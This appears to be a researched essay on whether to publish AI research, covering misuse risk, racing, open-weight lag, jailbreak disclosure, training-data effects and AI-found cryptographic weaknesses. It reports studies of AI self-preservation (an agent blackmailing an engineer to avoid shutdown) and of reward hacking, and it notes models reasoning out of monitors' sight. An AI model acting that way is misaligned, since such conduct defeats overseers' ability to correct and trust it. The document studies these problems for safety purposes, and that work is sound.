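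Shevlane and Dafoe suspected that many AI results were like this, because AI can imitate people and so can be used to exploit ordinary social interactions. Large technology companies also have to defend against much of the misuse, and their researchers could probably find the same insights on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would worsen security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than it does for software flaws.

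One reply is that the threats have changed since 2020. Much of the current worry concerns AI systems that attack software, and programmers can often fix software quickly. Another is that many defenders, unlike Facebook, cannot rediscover a laboratory's findings. A hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software may need a published explanation or a ready-made tool. Both replies are good reasons to judge each result separately, as the framework allows, but they do not show that openness always favours defence.

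### Does openness make companies race?

The framework covers deliberate misuse but not how publication affects competition between developers. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, discussed that effect in a 2017 article, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He thought openness was probably good in the short run because more people could use existing techniques, but he worried about its effect when developers come close to building AI that far exceeds human abilities.

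At that point, the leading developer might need to slow down to make its system safe. If it is six months ahead and needs four months for safety work, it can do all the work and still finish first. If sharing methods has cut its lead to two months, it has to skip half the work or let a less careful rival overtake it. Bostrom saw a stronger case for openness about safety techniques and recognised that openness could stop a small group from monopolising the technology, so he did not conclude that everything should be secret.

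The argument assumes that the leader would use its lead to work on safety, but it could instead build a still more powerful model. Secrecy can also cause a race, as it helped to do when American physicists overestimated the German bomb programme. Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge that outsiders cannot hold a laboratory to account for projects they know nothing about.

OpenAI's perplexity record is a harder case because it reveals the company's position in the race but not its methods. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman had modelled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, each team can go faster by neglecting safety, and the danger increases as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to neglect safety. On this view, OpenAI and Anthropic increased the danger by publishing their curves.

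But the teams in the model cannot agree to slow down together, and the two companies published their curves to make such an agreement possible, since a common limit requires a common measure. The measure they used, perplexity, covers only pretraining, and Mowshowitz notes that companies' scores are hard to compare because their models split text into units differently. If no agreement follows, competitors will have gained useful information about one another, while the public will only have learned more about the race.

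### How fast did others reproduce reasoning models?

The best recent test of withholding began on September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1. This reasoning model works through a problem in many written steps before answering. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and that results improved when the model had more time to think. It did not publish the training method. It also hid the model's full reasoning from users, citing reasons that included competitive advantage, user experience and its wish to monitor the reasoning.

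The Chinese company DeepSeek showed a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks later. In January 2025 it released R1, with the weights and a paper on the method. The central idea was simple. DeepSeek gave the model problems with answers that a program could check and rewarded it for correct answers, and the model learned to reason at greater length. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts R1 130 days behind the first closed model with an equal score, counting from the day OpenAI released the o1 preview.

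Within days of DeepSeek's paper, a group at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect in a small model that played a number game, using about $30 of computing. A small demonstration is much easier than building a model like R1, so the difference between days and months is not an exact measure of how much time OpenAI gained by withholding its method. It does suggest that most of the delay was over once someone published the method.

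OpenAI may have kept the secret for longer before o1 appeared than afterwards. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had a project called Q*, which had solved some school mathematics problems. It later reported that the project had continued under the name Strawberry. If this work led to o1, as press reports indicated, OpenAI had some form of the idea at least fourteen months before R1. Competitors caught up within about four months of seeing a product that worked. This fits Gidney's warning that announcing a solution attracts people to the problem.

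A published method may still not be enough for a company to catch up quickly. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's progress on a general index of AI capability. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in the second half of 2024, but Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that both increases came from large-scale training in reasoning, which Anthropic mastered later, even though DeepSeek's paper on the method was available for most of 2025. The data are sparse, and others attribute Anthropic's faster progress to AI systems that write code. But if nostalgebraist is right, AI developers also depend on tacit knowledge.

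### How far behind are open-weight models?

For misuse, the important date is often when anyone can download a comparable model and remove its safeguards. Several groups estimate how long this takes by finding the first closed model that matched an open-weight model's score. Raschka's calculation does this, as do Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of research on the subject, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compares results from 17 tests.

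| What was compared | Open-weight lag | Source |
|---|---:|---|
| Overall score, best model on December 3, 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Overall score, best American model on that day | 177 days | Raschka |
| Overall score, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking skills, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Hacking skills, GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
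| Nine public tests | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Eight private tests | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The lag was longer on private tests, perhaps because developers can train their models, deliberately or not, on public questions. It also seems longer for hacking than for overall ability. AISI measured a hacking gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap has since narrowed. The US government's CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

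These figures measure the time between releases, and a company may have had the ability for months before it released anything. The lag also depends on how and when the developer of the open-weight model releases it. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the Chinese company Moonshot offered the model through its online service on October 23 and promised the weights by November 4. Raschka puts the lag at 64 days when the weights came out, but it would have been 52 days if measured to the online release. By December 3 it had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared.

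Secrecy explains only part of the gap, because developers also need chips, money, data and skilled staff. Moonshot and Amazon both lacked the leading companies' secrets, yet on December 3 Amazon's Ergo was 84 days further behind than Moonshot's Kimi. Something else must account for that difference.

Some developers may also learn from a competitor's product instead of its papers, through distillation, which means training their own model on a stronger model's answers. American companies accuse Chinese ones of doing this on a large scale. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, replies that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved even after American companies strengthened their defences against distillation, and its developer, Moonshot, attributes the previous model's success to its own design. Moonshot has an interest in saying so, and one new model cannot settle the dispute. But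 where distillation works, a company that withholds its papers while selling access to its model still lets competitors learn from it in the easier way.

A developer can also reach the same score by a different method. The original method then stays secret, but its secrecy no longer prevents anyone from having the ability. For a decision about misuse, the lag is therefore a rough guide to how soon a comparable ability will be freely available, but it does not show how much sooner that would have happened if everyone had published.

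### Counting the months

An example shows when a delay is worth having. Suppose a company finds a training method that makes models much better at attacking a certain kind of software. Attackers need one month to use the method once it is public, and defenders need six months to prepare. If the company withholds the method, another developer finds and publishes it four months later, which is about how long others took to match o1.

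| Decision | Attackers ready | Defenders ready | Months exposed | Researchers' wait |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Publish at once | Month 1 | Month 6 | 5 | 0 months |
| Withhold and tell nobody | Month 5 | Month 10 | 5 | 4 months |
| Withhold but tell defenders | Month 5 | Month 6 | 1 | 4 months |

Telling nobody postpones the dangerous period by four months but does not shorten it, because the defenders also start four months later. The delay improves safety only if something else improves in the meantime. Telling only the defenders removes four months of exposure, but outside researchers who could have used the method get it four months later. The choice then depends on whether a month of exposure does more harm than a month of lost research.

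The company will rarely be able to reach every defender. If it reaches those responsible for half of the vulnerable systems, the same four-month wait shortens the average exposure by only two months, to three months. The loss to research may also last longer than the wait, since in the study of peacetime secrecy orders it continued after publication.

The benefit of withholding also depends on how long a fix takes. If defenders can prepare in one month, as quickly as attackers can, withholding only delays research. If defenders need three years, four months of warning cuts their exposure from 35 months to 31. Withholding reduces exposure by the largest proportion when defenders can finish most of their work before someone else finds the result.

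### Rediscovery with the help of AI

AI can shorten the time before someone else finds a withheld result. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported an experiment with the browser Firefox, whose developers publish security fixes before users receive the update. Researchers gave these fixes to GLM-5.3. The developers had not published any attacks, but the fixes revealed enough about the flaws for the model to produce working attacks on six releases of the browser. Each attack cost about $1,000 to produce and needed only one click from the victim.

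In the earlier example, suppose AI cuts the time to rediscovery from four months to two. The attackers are then ready in month 3 and the briefed defenders in month 6, so the defenders are exposed for three months instead of one. AI could also help defenders prepare a fix faster, but it cannot so easily speed up testing the fix and installing it on millions of machines, and in the Firefox experiment the danger arose during installation.

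The open-weight gap may also give a rough forecast of how long it helps to withhold a result that an AI model finds. Suppose a company makes a hacking discovery with a private model, then releases the model three months later. If open-weight models catch up six or seven months after that release, outsiders could have a model of similar ability nine or ten months after the discovery. They might take longer to reproduce the result, because they would still have to point the model at the right problem and pay for enough computing. A rival laboratory with its own private model could be much faster, as the December findings on encryption suggest, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not reveal how much time separated their discoveries.

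## Should AI safety results be published more freely than capability results?

A company can profit from a capability result without telling anyone, but a safety result does much less good if its owner keeps it secret, because every developer's models can cause harm. If Anthropic learned how to stop its models from deceiving people and told nobody, people who use OpenAI's or DeepSeek's models would be no safer. Competitors may not want to pay for the research themselves, but they have less reason to refuse a cheap method that someone else has already tested.

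Outsiders also need published evidence to check a company's claims about its own models. One counterexample can refute a claim that a model is safe, but the company has a commercial interest in not finding any. Outsiders can search for counterexamples much more easily if they know what the company tested and how.

These are strong arguments for publishing safety results, as long as the results do not also make AI more dangerous, which some may have done.

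### Safety methods that also made models more capable

Reinforcement learning from human feedback began partly as safety research. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train an AI system on people's judgments of which of two behaviours was better. The system could then learn a goal that nobody knew how to write as a formula. In early 2022 OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, a language model that often failed to follow users' instructions. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) to those of the original, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November, used the same approach.

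The method taught models to refuse some harmful requests, but it also helped turn them into a product that set off a commercial race. Christiano argued in 2023 that the research had still been worthwhile, because companies would soon have developed something similar anyway and because safety researchers needed a simple method that worked before they could study harder problems. The first reason, independent rediscovery, applies to any safety method with obvious commercial value.

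Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, has a less clear record. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described induction heads, small components that help a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Later that year a team based mainly at Stanford used simple tests inspired by this work to learn why a type of model that needs less computation than the transformer performed worse. The team then designed H3, a model that narrowed the gap.

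It is debatable how much H3 owed to interpretability and how much it mattered. In the discussion of *Interpretability externalities case study*, a forum post about H3, one commenter thought the paper should not change anyone's mind much in either direction. Researchers have often tried to build extra structure into neural networks, and most of these designs have lost out to simpler ones trained on a larger scale. One exception is attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates each word to others. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford website, credits the close study of attention with "numerous fundamental improvements". The essay is defending interpretability against doubts about its usefulness, but the same evidence would worry anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast.

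### The argument over publishing interpretability research

H3 helped start a debate in 2023 about whether to publish interpretability research at all. The forum post *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, which drew a long discussion, proposed that researchers judge each project separately. They would publish most work widely but first show a few trusted people anything that might greatly advance capabilities.

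Some commenters thought even this was too cautious. They argued that far fewer people worked on interpretability than on capabilities, so a published paper should help interpretability more. Publication could also draw academics into safety research who would otherwise work on making models more capable.

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, quoted by one commenter, added that software tools improve because people use them. Thousands of people have reported bugs in the standard neural network libraries, fixed them and added features. An interpretability tool kept inside one lab would get none of this help. 1a3orn would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone could then look inside their own models fairly easily.

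The critics replied that anyone who understands a model well enough to make it safe probably also understands it well enough to improve it. They thought interpretability had seemed harmless only because it did not yet work well. One compared interpretability to quantum mechanics, which does not divide neatly into a part for reactors and a part for bombs. He also doubted that researchers could tell in advance which findings would mostly help safety, because it might take years to find out.

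If he is right, judging each project separately will sometimes fail, and a long run of harmless papers offers little reassurance, because one exceptional finding could matter more than all of them. But his argument is mainly a reason to hesitate before publishing a breakthrough. Most papers are closer to finding one more component like those already known, and his argument gives little reason to withhold those.

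Developers have since come to need interpretability for everyday supervision, which strengthens the case for sharing it. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained that Anthropic's team had moved away from trying to understand neural networks completely and towards uses such as catching misbehaviour that a model does not mention in its written reasoning. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Developers with this problem need another way to supervise their models. Sharing a technique that only detects problems is also less likely to help someone build a stronger model than sharing a full explanation of how a model works.

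### Two organisations that chose secrecy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, went much further than the 2023 proposal. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that MIRI would keep new results private unless staff decided to release a particular one. MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about how advanced AI might think and pursue goals, and it feared that the answers could also help people build such AI sooner. Soares also hoped that researchers would think more freely if they did not have to ask at every step whether an idea was safe to share.

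Two years later MIRI said that this research had largely failed and that MIRI's leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. It has since turned to persuading governments and the public to stop the development of the most advanced AI. Outsiders cannot judge whether the secrecy prevented any harm, but it kept other researchers from correcting the work while it was under way and from learning in detail why it failed.

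Conjecture, a London company founded in 2022, worked on AI safety but expected some of that work to produce ideas for more capable systems. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) set rules for information that might speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The company published the policy so that others could copy it.

Each project was secret, private or public. Only people on a written list could know about a secret project, while staff could discuss a private one with certain groups. Any new project that might conceivably advance capabilities started out secret. Nuclear law also defaults to secrecy when there is doubt. A private project could be published only if every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agreed.

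Conjecture used arithmetic to explain why it did not trust even its own staff with everything. If each of 30 employees has a 95 percent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is about 21 percent. It rises to 74 percent if each employee is 99 percent reliable and falls to 4 percent if each is 90 percent reliable. The company also told staff not to reveal its interest in techniques that others had already published, because doing so could draw attention to those techniques. Gidney later made the same point about announcing quantum circuits.

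Conjecture later reported that many organisations had expressed support for the policy but none had publicly committed to a similar one. The company changed its research plans, and its chief executive, Connor Leahy, spent much of his time talking to politicians. Anthropic took a more flexible approach. It has said that it considers no research area automatically safe to publish and weighs the expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up AI, with a formal review for difficult cases.

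### Reporting dangerous flaws

Some safety findings are dangerous because they show how to misuse a model that people already use. The best-known kind is a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Coordinated disclosure suits these findings, as it does software flaws, provided the finder leaves the working details out of the published account.

Many developers have made it difficult to report flaws in their AI systems. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that 44 percent of the companies it covered did not mention AI in their rules for reporting flaws. Another 39 percent either dismissed reports about AI or had no way to receive them.

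In the spring of 2025 Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a large group of co-authors put forward three remedies, which Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) describes:

- Researchers would use a standard form to report flaws and follow rules of good conduct, such as protecting users' privacy.
- Companies would promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith, or to close their accounts.
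- A central office would pass each report to every affected company and keep a public record of what the companies did about it.

The central office matters because a flaw in one model often exists in others trained on similar data. Reporting it to a single company may leave the others exposed.

Parts of the plan now exist. In January 2026 the security company HackerOne launched a standard promise of legal protection that AI companies can adopt, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). In July *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) introduced FLARE-AI, a website that turns a person's answers into one report for many recipients. It requires six answers and accepts up to 30. When it opened it was still a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports.

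One option is to report a flaw to the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software flaws since 1988. Lauren McIlvenny, who advised the project described in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, explains there that the center can check whether other products share a flaw and then arrange disclosure with all the companies concerned.

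The most dangerous flaws are often the hardest to report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that among leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a definite way to report jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Both companies require the finder to sign a confidentiality agreement. Unlike coordinated disclosure, these agreements can keep the finder silent even after the company has fixed the flaw. It is also unclear whether the finder may warn another company with the same flaw.

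In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI evidence that one of its models had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. This was only one case, but he and Gleave suggest that companies may stay silent more generally because, if they record a danger, they may later have to explain in court why they did not act.

Anthropic has shown that less restrictive rules are possible. The US government reportedly suspended access to Claude Fable 5 because of concern about its hacking abilities. Anthropic then opened a reporting programme for hacking jailbreaks that requires no confidentiality agreement. People who find a jailbreak can tell other affected companies, and can publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want similar rules for weapons jailbreaks. Their proposal would keep harmful answers and complete prompts confidential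 but let researchers describe a flaw in general terms once it is fixed or after an agreed delay.

Researchers who test models for dangerous knowledge also separate a finding from its details. The Virology Capabilities Test, which the nonprofit SecureBio and its partners introduced in 2025, asks about practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists scored about 22 percent on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 percent. The researchers published these scores but not the full set of questions. Outsiders have to trust that the questions are good unless the researchers let independent experts see them.

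### Research that ends up in training data

Keeping test questions private also helps keep them out of AI training data. AI companies train their models on huge collections of text from the internet, including papers about AI, so a model could learn published questions before it is tested on them. This problem has no parallel in nuclear physics or cryptography. Publishing a paper about bombs, for example, does not change how a bomb behaves.

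The simplest resulting problem is test contamination. If a model has seen the questions and answers during training, it may score well only because it memorized them. This error can be dangerous in a safety test, because a model may behave well in the published scenario but badly in a new one.

Many researchers therefore add a canary string to their test files, a long random sequence of characters that appears nowhere else. BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models, made the practice well known. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, its training data probably included some of the marked files.

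The string protects a test only if developers look for it and everyone who copies the test copies the string too. A news story or forum post that retells a question usually leaves it out. In 2023 OpenAI reported that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally ended up in GPT-4's training data, so the company excluded that test from its results.

Researchers can also use older models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a published scenario in which an AI agent can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose initial training predated the scenario's publication. But this solution becomes less useful over time, because researchers most need to understand the newest models.

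### Does writing about dangerous AI make AI dangerous?

A less obvious worry is that models learn how to behave from descriptions of AI. If most of the text about AI assistants in a model's training data concerns deception and rebellion, the model may act that way when told it is an AI assistant. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. Anthropic had a related problem in 2025, when an early version of Claude Opus 4 seemed to have learned about a fictional company used in one of Anthropic's safety experiments, because public transcripts of the experiment had got into the training data.

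In January 2025 Nathan Hu and colleagues, working with Anthropic, tested the idea by further training existing models on two sets of invented documents. The first set described Claude as prone to reward hacking, which means getting a high score without properly doing the task, and the second described it as the opposite. Neither set gave examples of how to cheat. Models trained on the first set became more likely to cheat, although the training that companies normally do afterwards removed the most serious effects.

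*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) was the first controlled study to train models from scratch. It compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters each, which is small by current standards. Each was trained on about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of text, and the training text differed mainly in what it said about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary web text plus millions of invented articles, stories and papers, which made up about 1 percent of the total. These documents showed AI systems misbehaving for one model and behaving well for the other.

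The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with a choice between a good action and a harmful but tempting one, such as avoiding shutdown. They had based the invented documents on 2,671 of these scenarios, and they used the other 1,503 to test whether the effect spread to new situations. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action.

| What the model read | Scenarios in the invented documents | New scenarios |
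|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with little about AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that stories of misbehaviour do harm is weaker than it first appears. Adding them to the training data raised the rate of harmful choices by only six percentage points, and not at all in new scenarios. A model that chose at random would pick the harmful action half the time, so a score of 51 percent shows little preference for it. After the researchers trained all four models further as assistants, the model trained on stories of misbehaviour chose the harmful action less often than the one trained only on ordinary text. However, some ways of adding such documents late in training did cause a lasting increase in harmful choices.

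The filtered model gives better evidence that ordinary writing about AI has some effect, since its rate was 14 points lower in one set of scenarios and 18 points lower in the other. But the filter flagged about 9 percent of the initial training data, including science fiction about evil machines and general discussion of AI, so the experiment cannot show how much of the difference came from safety research.

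Good examples had the largest effect, and it persisted after the further training. When instructed after that training to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the harmful action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on good examples did two to four percentage points worse on average on tests of general ability. Many of these documents described an AI that considered a harmful action and rejected it, so writing about misbehaviour does not seem harmful in itself.

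Tice and colleagues warn that their small models answered simple two-choice questions, and that they had the resources to train each version only once. Larger models with much more later training might respond differently. If the result holds, developers can deal with most of the problem by adding good examples to the training data, which would do more than asking researchers to stop publishing. The researchers still see reason to filter some material out of the training data, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, because a model might use them to work out when someone is watching. Developers can filter this material without hiding the research from people.

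### What publication has bought

Tice and colleagues could do this study only because others had published so much. They used a public collection of web text, a public recipe for the later training and an existing model as their baseline. Each version took about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip, so few outside groups could have afforded to develop those resources too. Tice and colleagues have also released their own models, data and tests.

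Four months later Kutasov and colleagues described how Anthropic had dealt with similar behaviour in a commercial model. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI refused to do something unethical. The examples closely resembled the tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, yet the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

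Training on conversations in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and asked the AI for advice worked as well as training on a set of test-like examples 28 times as large. The conversations were much less similar to the test, since the AI never had to resist temptation itself. The model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. The most important step in preparing the conversations was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 percent.

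Invented documents also helped. In one experiment, a large set about Claude's constitution, combined with stories of admirable AI, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. This fits the results from the much smaller models, although Anthropic added its documents after the initial training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), published with code that month, describes a related method. It reports that two models with identical later training could adopt different values if they had first been trained on different descriptions of how they should behave. A developer with bad intentions could use the same technique, but would have to supply the harmful values, and there are simpler ways to train a model to do harm.

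Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on scenarios like the test could bring the blackmail rate close to zero without making the model behave much better elsewhere. This negative result may be the most valuable finding for other companies, because a company that did not know about it might see its test score improve and wrongly believe it had fixed its model. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on Claude because Anthropic does not release its weights, but they can try the methods on open-weight models.

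AI systems can now use published research too. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude worked on ten kinds of failure, including deception and violations of privacy. For each, it searched the literature, proposed methods and training data, and trained models to do better on public tests. It improved the scores in all ten cases without making the models less capable. If the papers and tests had been secret, Claude would have had much less to work with. But Claude was training models to do well on those tests, so developers also need tests that neither Claude nor the models have seen.

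## Who decides when AI finds weaknesses in encryption?

Claude improved other models by searching the literature and combining known methods, and the same skills help AI systems break codes. In 2026 these skills led to two separate sets of findings about cryptography. Anthropic published one set in July and November. Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping the other secret, and the NSA has reportedly asked AI companies to stop looking for more. The companies say the two sets are unrelated, though news of the secret one came out within days of Anthropic's November papers.

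### The findings that Anthropic published

On July 28 Anthropic published two attacks found by Claude Mythos, a model it had not yet released. One was on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. HAWK was a candidate for a future standard that would resist quantum computers, but was not yet in use. The cryptographer Green (2026) explained in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* that the attack roughly halved HAWK's security as measured in bits. Breaking a scheme with 128 bits of security takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. With 64 bits it takes about 2⁶⁴, which is 18 billion billion times fewer. The designers could restore the margin by doubling the size of the keys, but HAWK's main advantage was its efficiency, so there would be much less reason to use it.

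Green was particularly concerned that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. Claude had extended tools that cryptographers already knew well. Withholding the attack might not have kept the weakness hidden for long, since other capable models can read the same papers.

The other July result improved an attack on a weakened form of AES, the standard cipher for most encrypted data. AES scrambles data in ten or more rounds, and cryptographers attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's safety margin. Neither result put anyone's messages at risk, and the HAWK attack came before anyone had installed the scheme, when a warning is easiest to act on.

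On November 16, Anthropic sent several outside experts four papers on lattice cryptography, a leading defense against attacks by quantum computers. It published the papers on November 30. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which included some of those experts, issued its own assessment the same day.

Even two weeks of limited sharing started rumours. Researchers discussed the work at a closed meeting at MIT, and an Anthropic researcher posted a cryptic message on X before the papers were out. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Cryptography Breakthroughs Spark Confusion, Government Warnings* (2026), the message fed speculation that Anthropic had broken encryption.

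### Why Anthropic could publish an attack on a standard

A lattice is a regular grid of points. Lattice cryptography protects secrets with problems such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position, which is easy on graph paper but extremely hard in hundreds of dimensions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American civilian standards for cryptography, chose several schemes that use structured lattices. The repeating algebraic pattern in these lattices makes the schemes faster. Anthropic's most important result was a method for a quantum computer to exploit that pattern.

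The method is faster in that its running time grows more slowly as the structured part of the lattice gets larger. A method like this can still be slower at every size anyone uses. In an example with invented numbers, the old attack takes 2^(n/2) steps on a structure of size n, and the new one takes n^(20 × log₂ n).

| Size of the structure (n) | Steps in the old attack | Steps in the new attack |
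|---:|---:|---:|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹²⁸⁰ |
| 1,024 | 2⁵¹² | 2²⁰⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2²⁸⁸⁰ |
| 8,192 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2³³⁸⁰ |
| 65,536 | 2³²⁷⁶⁸ | 2⁵¹²⁰ |

The new attack wins somewhere between 4,096 and 8,192, but by then neither attack is possible. The observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms.

The standardized schemes use sizes of 256, 512 or 1,024, according to Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026). CIRG estimated in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few for the attack to break the smallest versions of the two main standards, and called the attack's scale "galactic". Older attacks on these standards would take far less computing, but still much more than anyone has available.

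Publication therefore gave attackers nothing they could use, but it warned defenders that the structure in these lattices might be a weakness. CIRG advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. It also advised them to choose the highest security level they could support, combine schemes based on different mathematics, and build systems that let them replace a scheme quickly. Cryptographers could hardly have given this advice without knowing what kind of lattice was in doubt.

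Anthropic also found no attack for ordinary computers better than those already known on any mainstream lattice scheme, and some of its results strengthened the case for unstructured lattices. CIRG asked AI companies to report failed attacks routinely, including which systems resisted and how much effort went into the attempts.

Publishing still carried some risk, because CIRG expected others to improve the attack soon and hostile researchers can build on the published papers too. But to use the attack, they would need a quantum computer far larger than any that exists, so defenders should have time to respond if it improves.

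### The findings that the companies withheld

The secret findings concern cryptography in use today. According to the Axios report *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), AI companies and the Trump administration had discussed the problem privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and another federal office that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not cracked the encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

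On December 2, the NSA and two other federal bodies first officially told the public, in a joint statement, that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. The statement named no algorithm and described no "immediate and widespread threat". Separately, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. It also published guidance on removing several older methods, including some that many websites use, as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. Readers cannot infer from this list what the companies found, because the government had already not approved those methods for such networks.

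Eight large technology companies supported the warning after private briefings (Sabin and Olson, 2026, *Tech giants issue urgent AI encryption warning*). Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that he had heard something specific and said, "Yes, it's a big deal" (Political Wire, 2026, *Eight Tech Giants Make Urgent AI Encryption Warning*). Outside experts had to guess what it was. Edoardo Persichetti, who has researched mathematical cryptography, told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was rare and had surprised him (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

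When Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed their part on December 5, they also said that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. The dates might have shown which generation of model found the weaknesses, and so how soon a competitor could do the same. But without the dates, outsiders cannot tell how long the companies and the government waited before warning the public.

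Other details come from unnamed sources. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that the secret findings, not the lattice papers, prompted the NSA's warning. Those findings reportedly did not break RSA-2048, a widely used version of the 1977 RSA public-key system.

Not naming the algorithm made the discoveries harder to copy, but left owners of every older system wondering whether theirs was the weak one. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply in price. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security expert Soghoian (2026) argued that a major upgrade is expensive to make in a panic. He wanted the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak, and to have NIST speak for it publicly instead of the NSA.

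### What the NSA asked for

On December 6 Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The sources said Google's work had almost stopped in November, and one said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. Geo News carried the Reuters report as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

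The accounts differ on how complete the pauses were. VandeHei was not sure that every company had complied. According to Faisal's summary of a New York Times report, the NSA asked Anthropic and OpenAI to confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. Anthropic still published its lattice papers at the end of November.

The NSA is also considering three longer-term rules, which it has shown to the companies:

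- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings from AI code-breaking.

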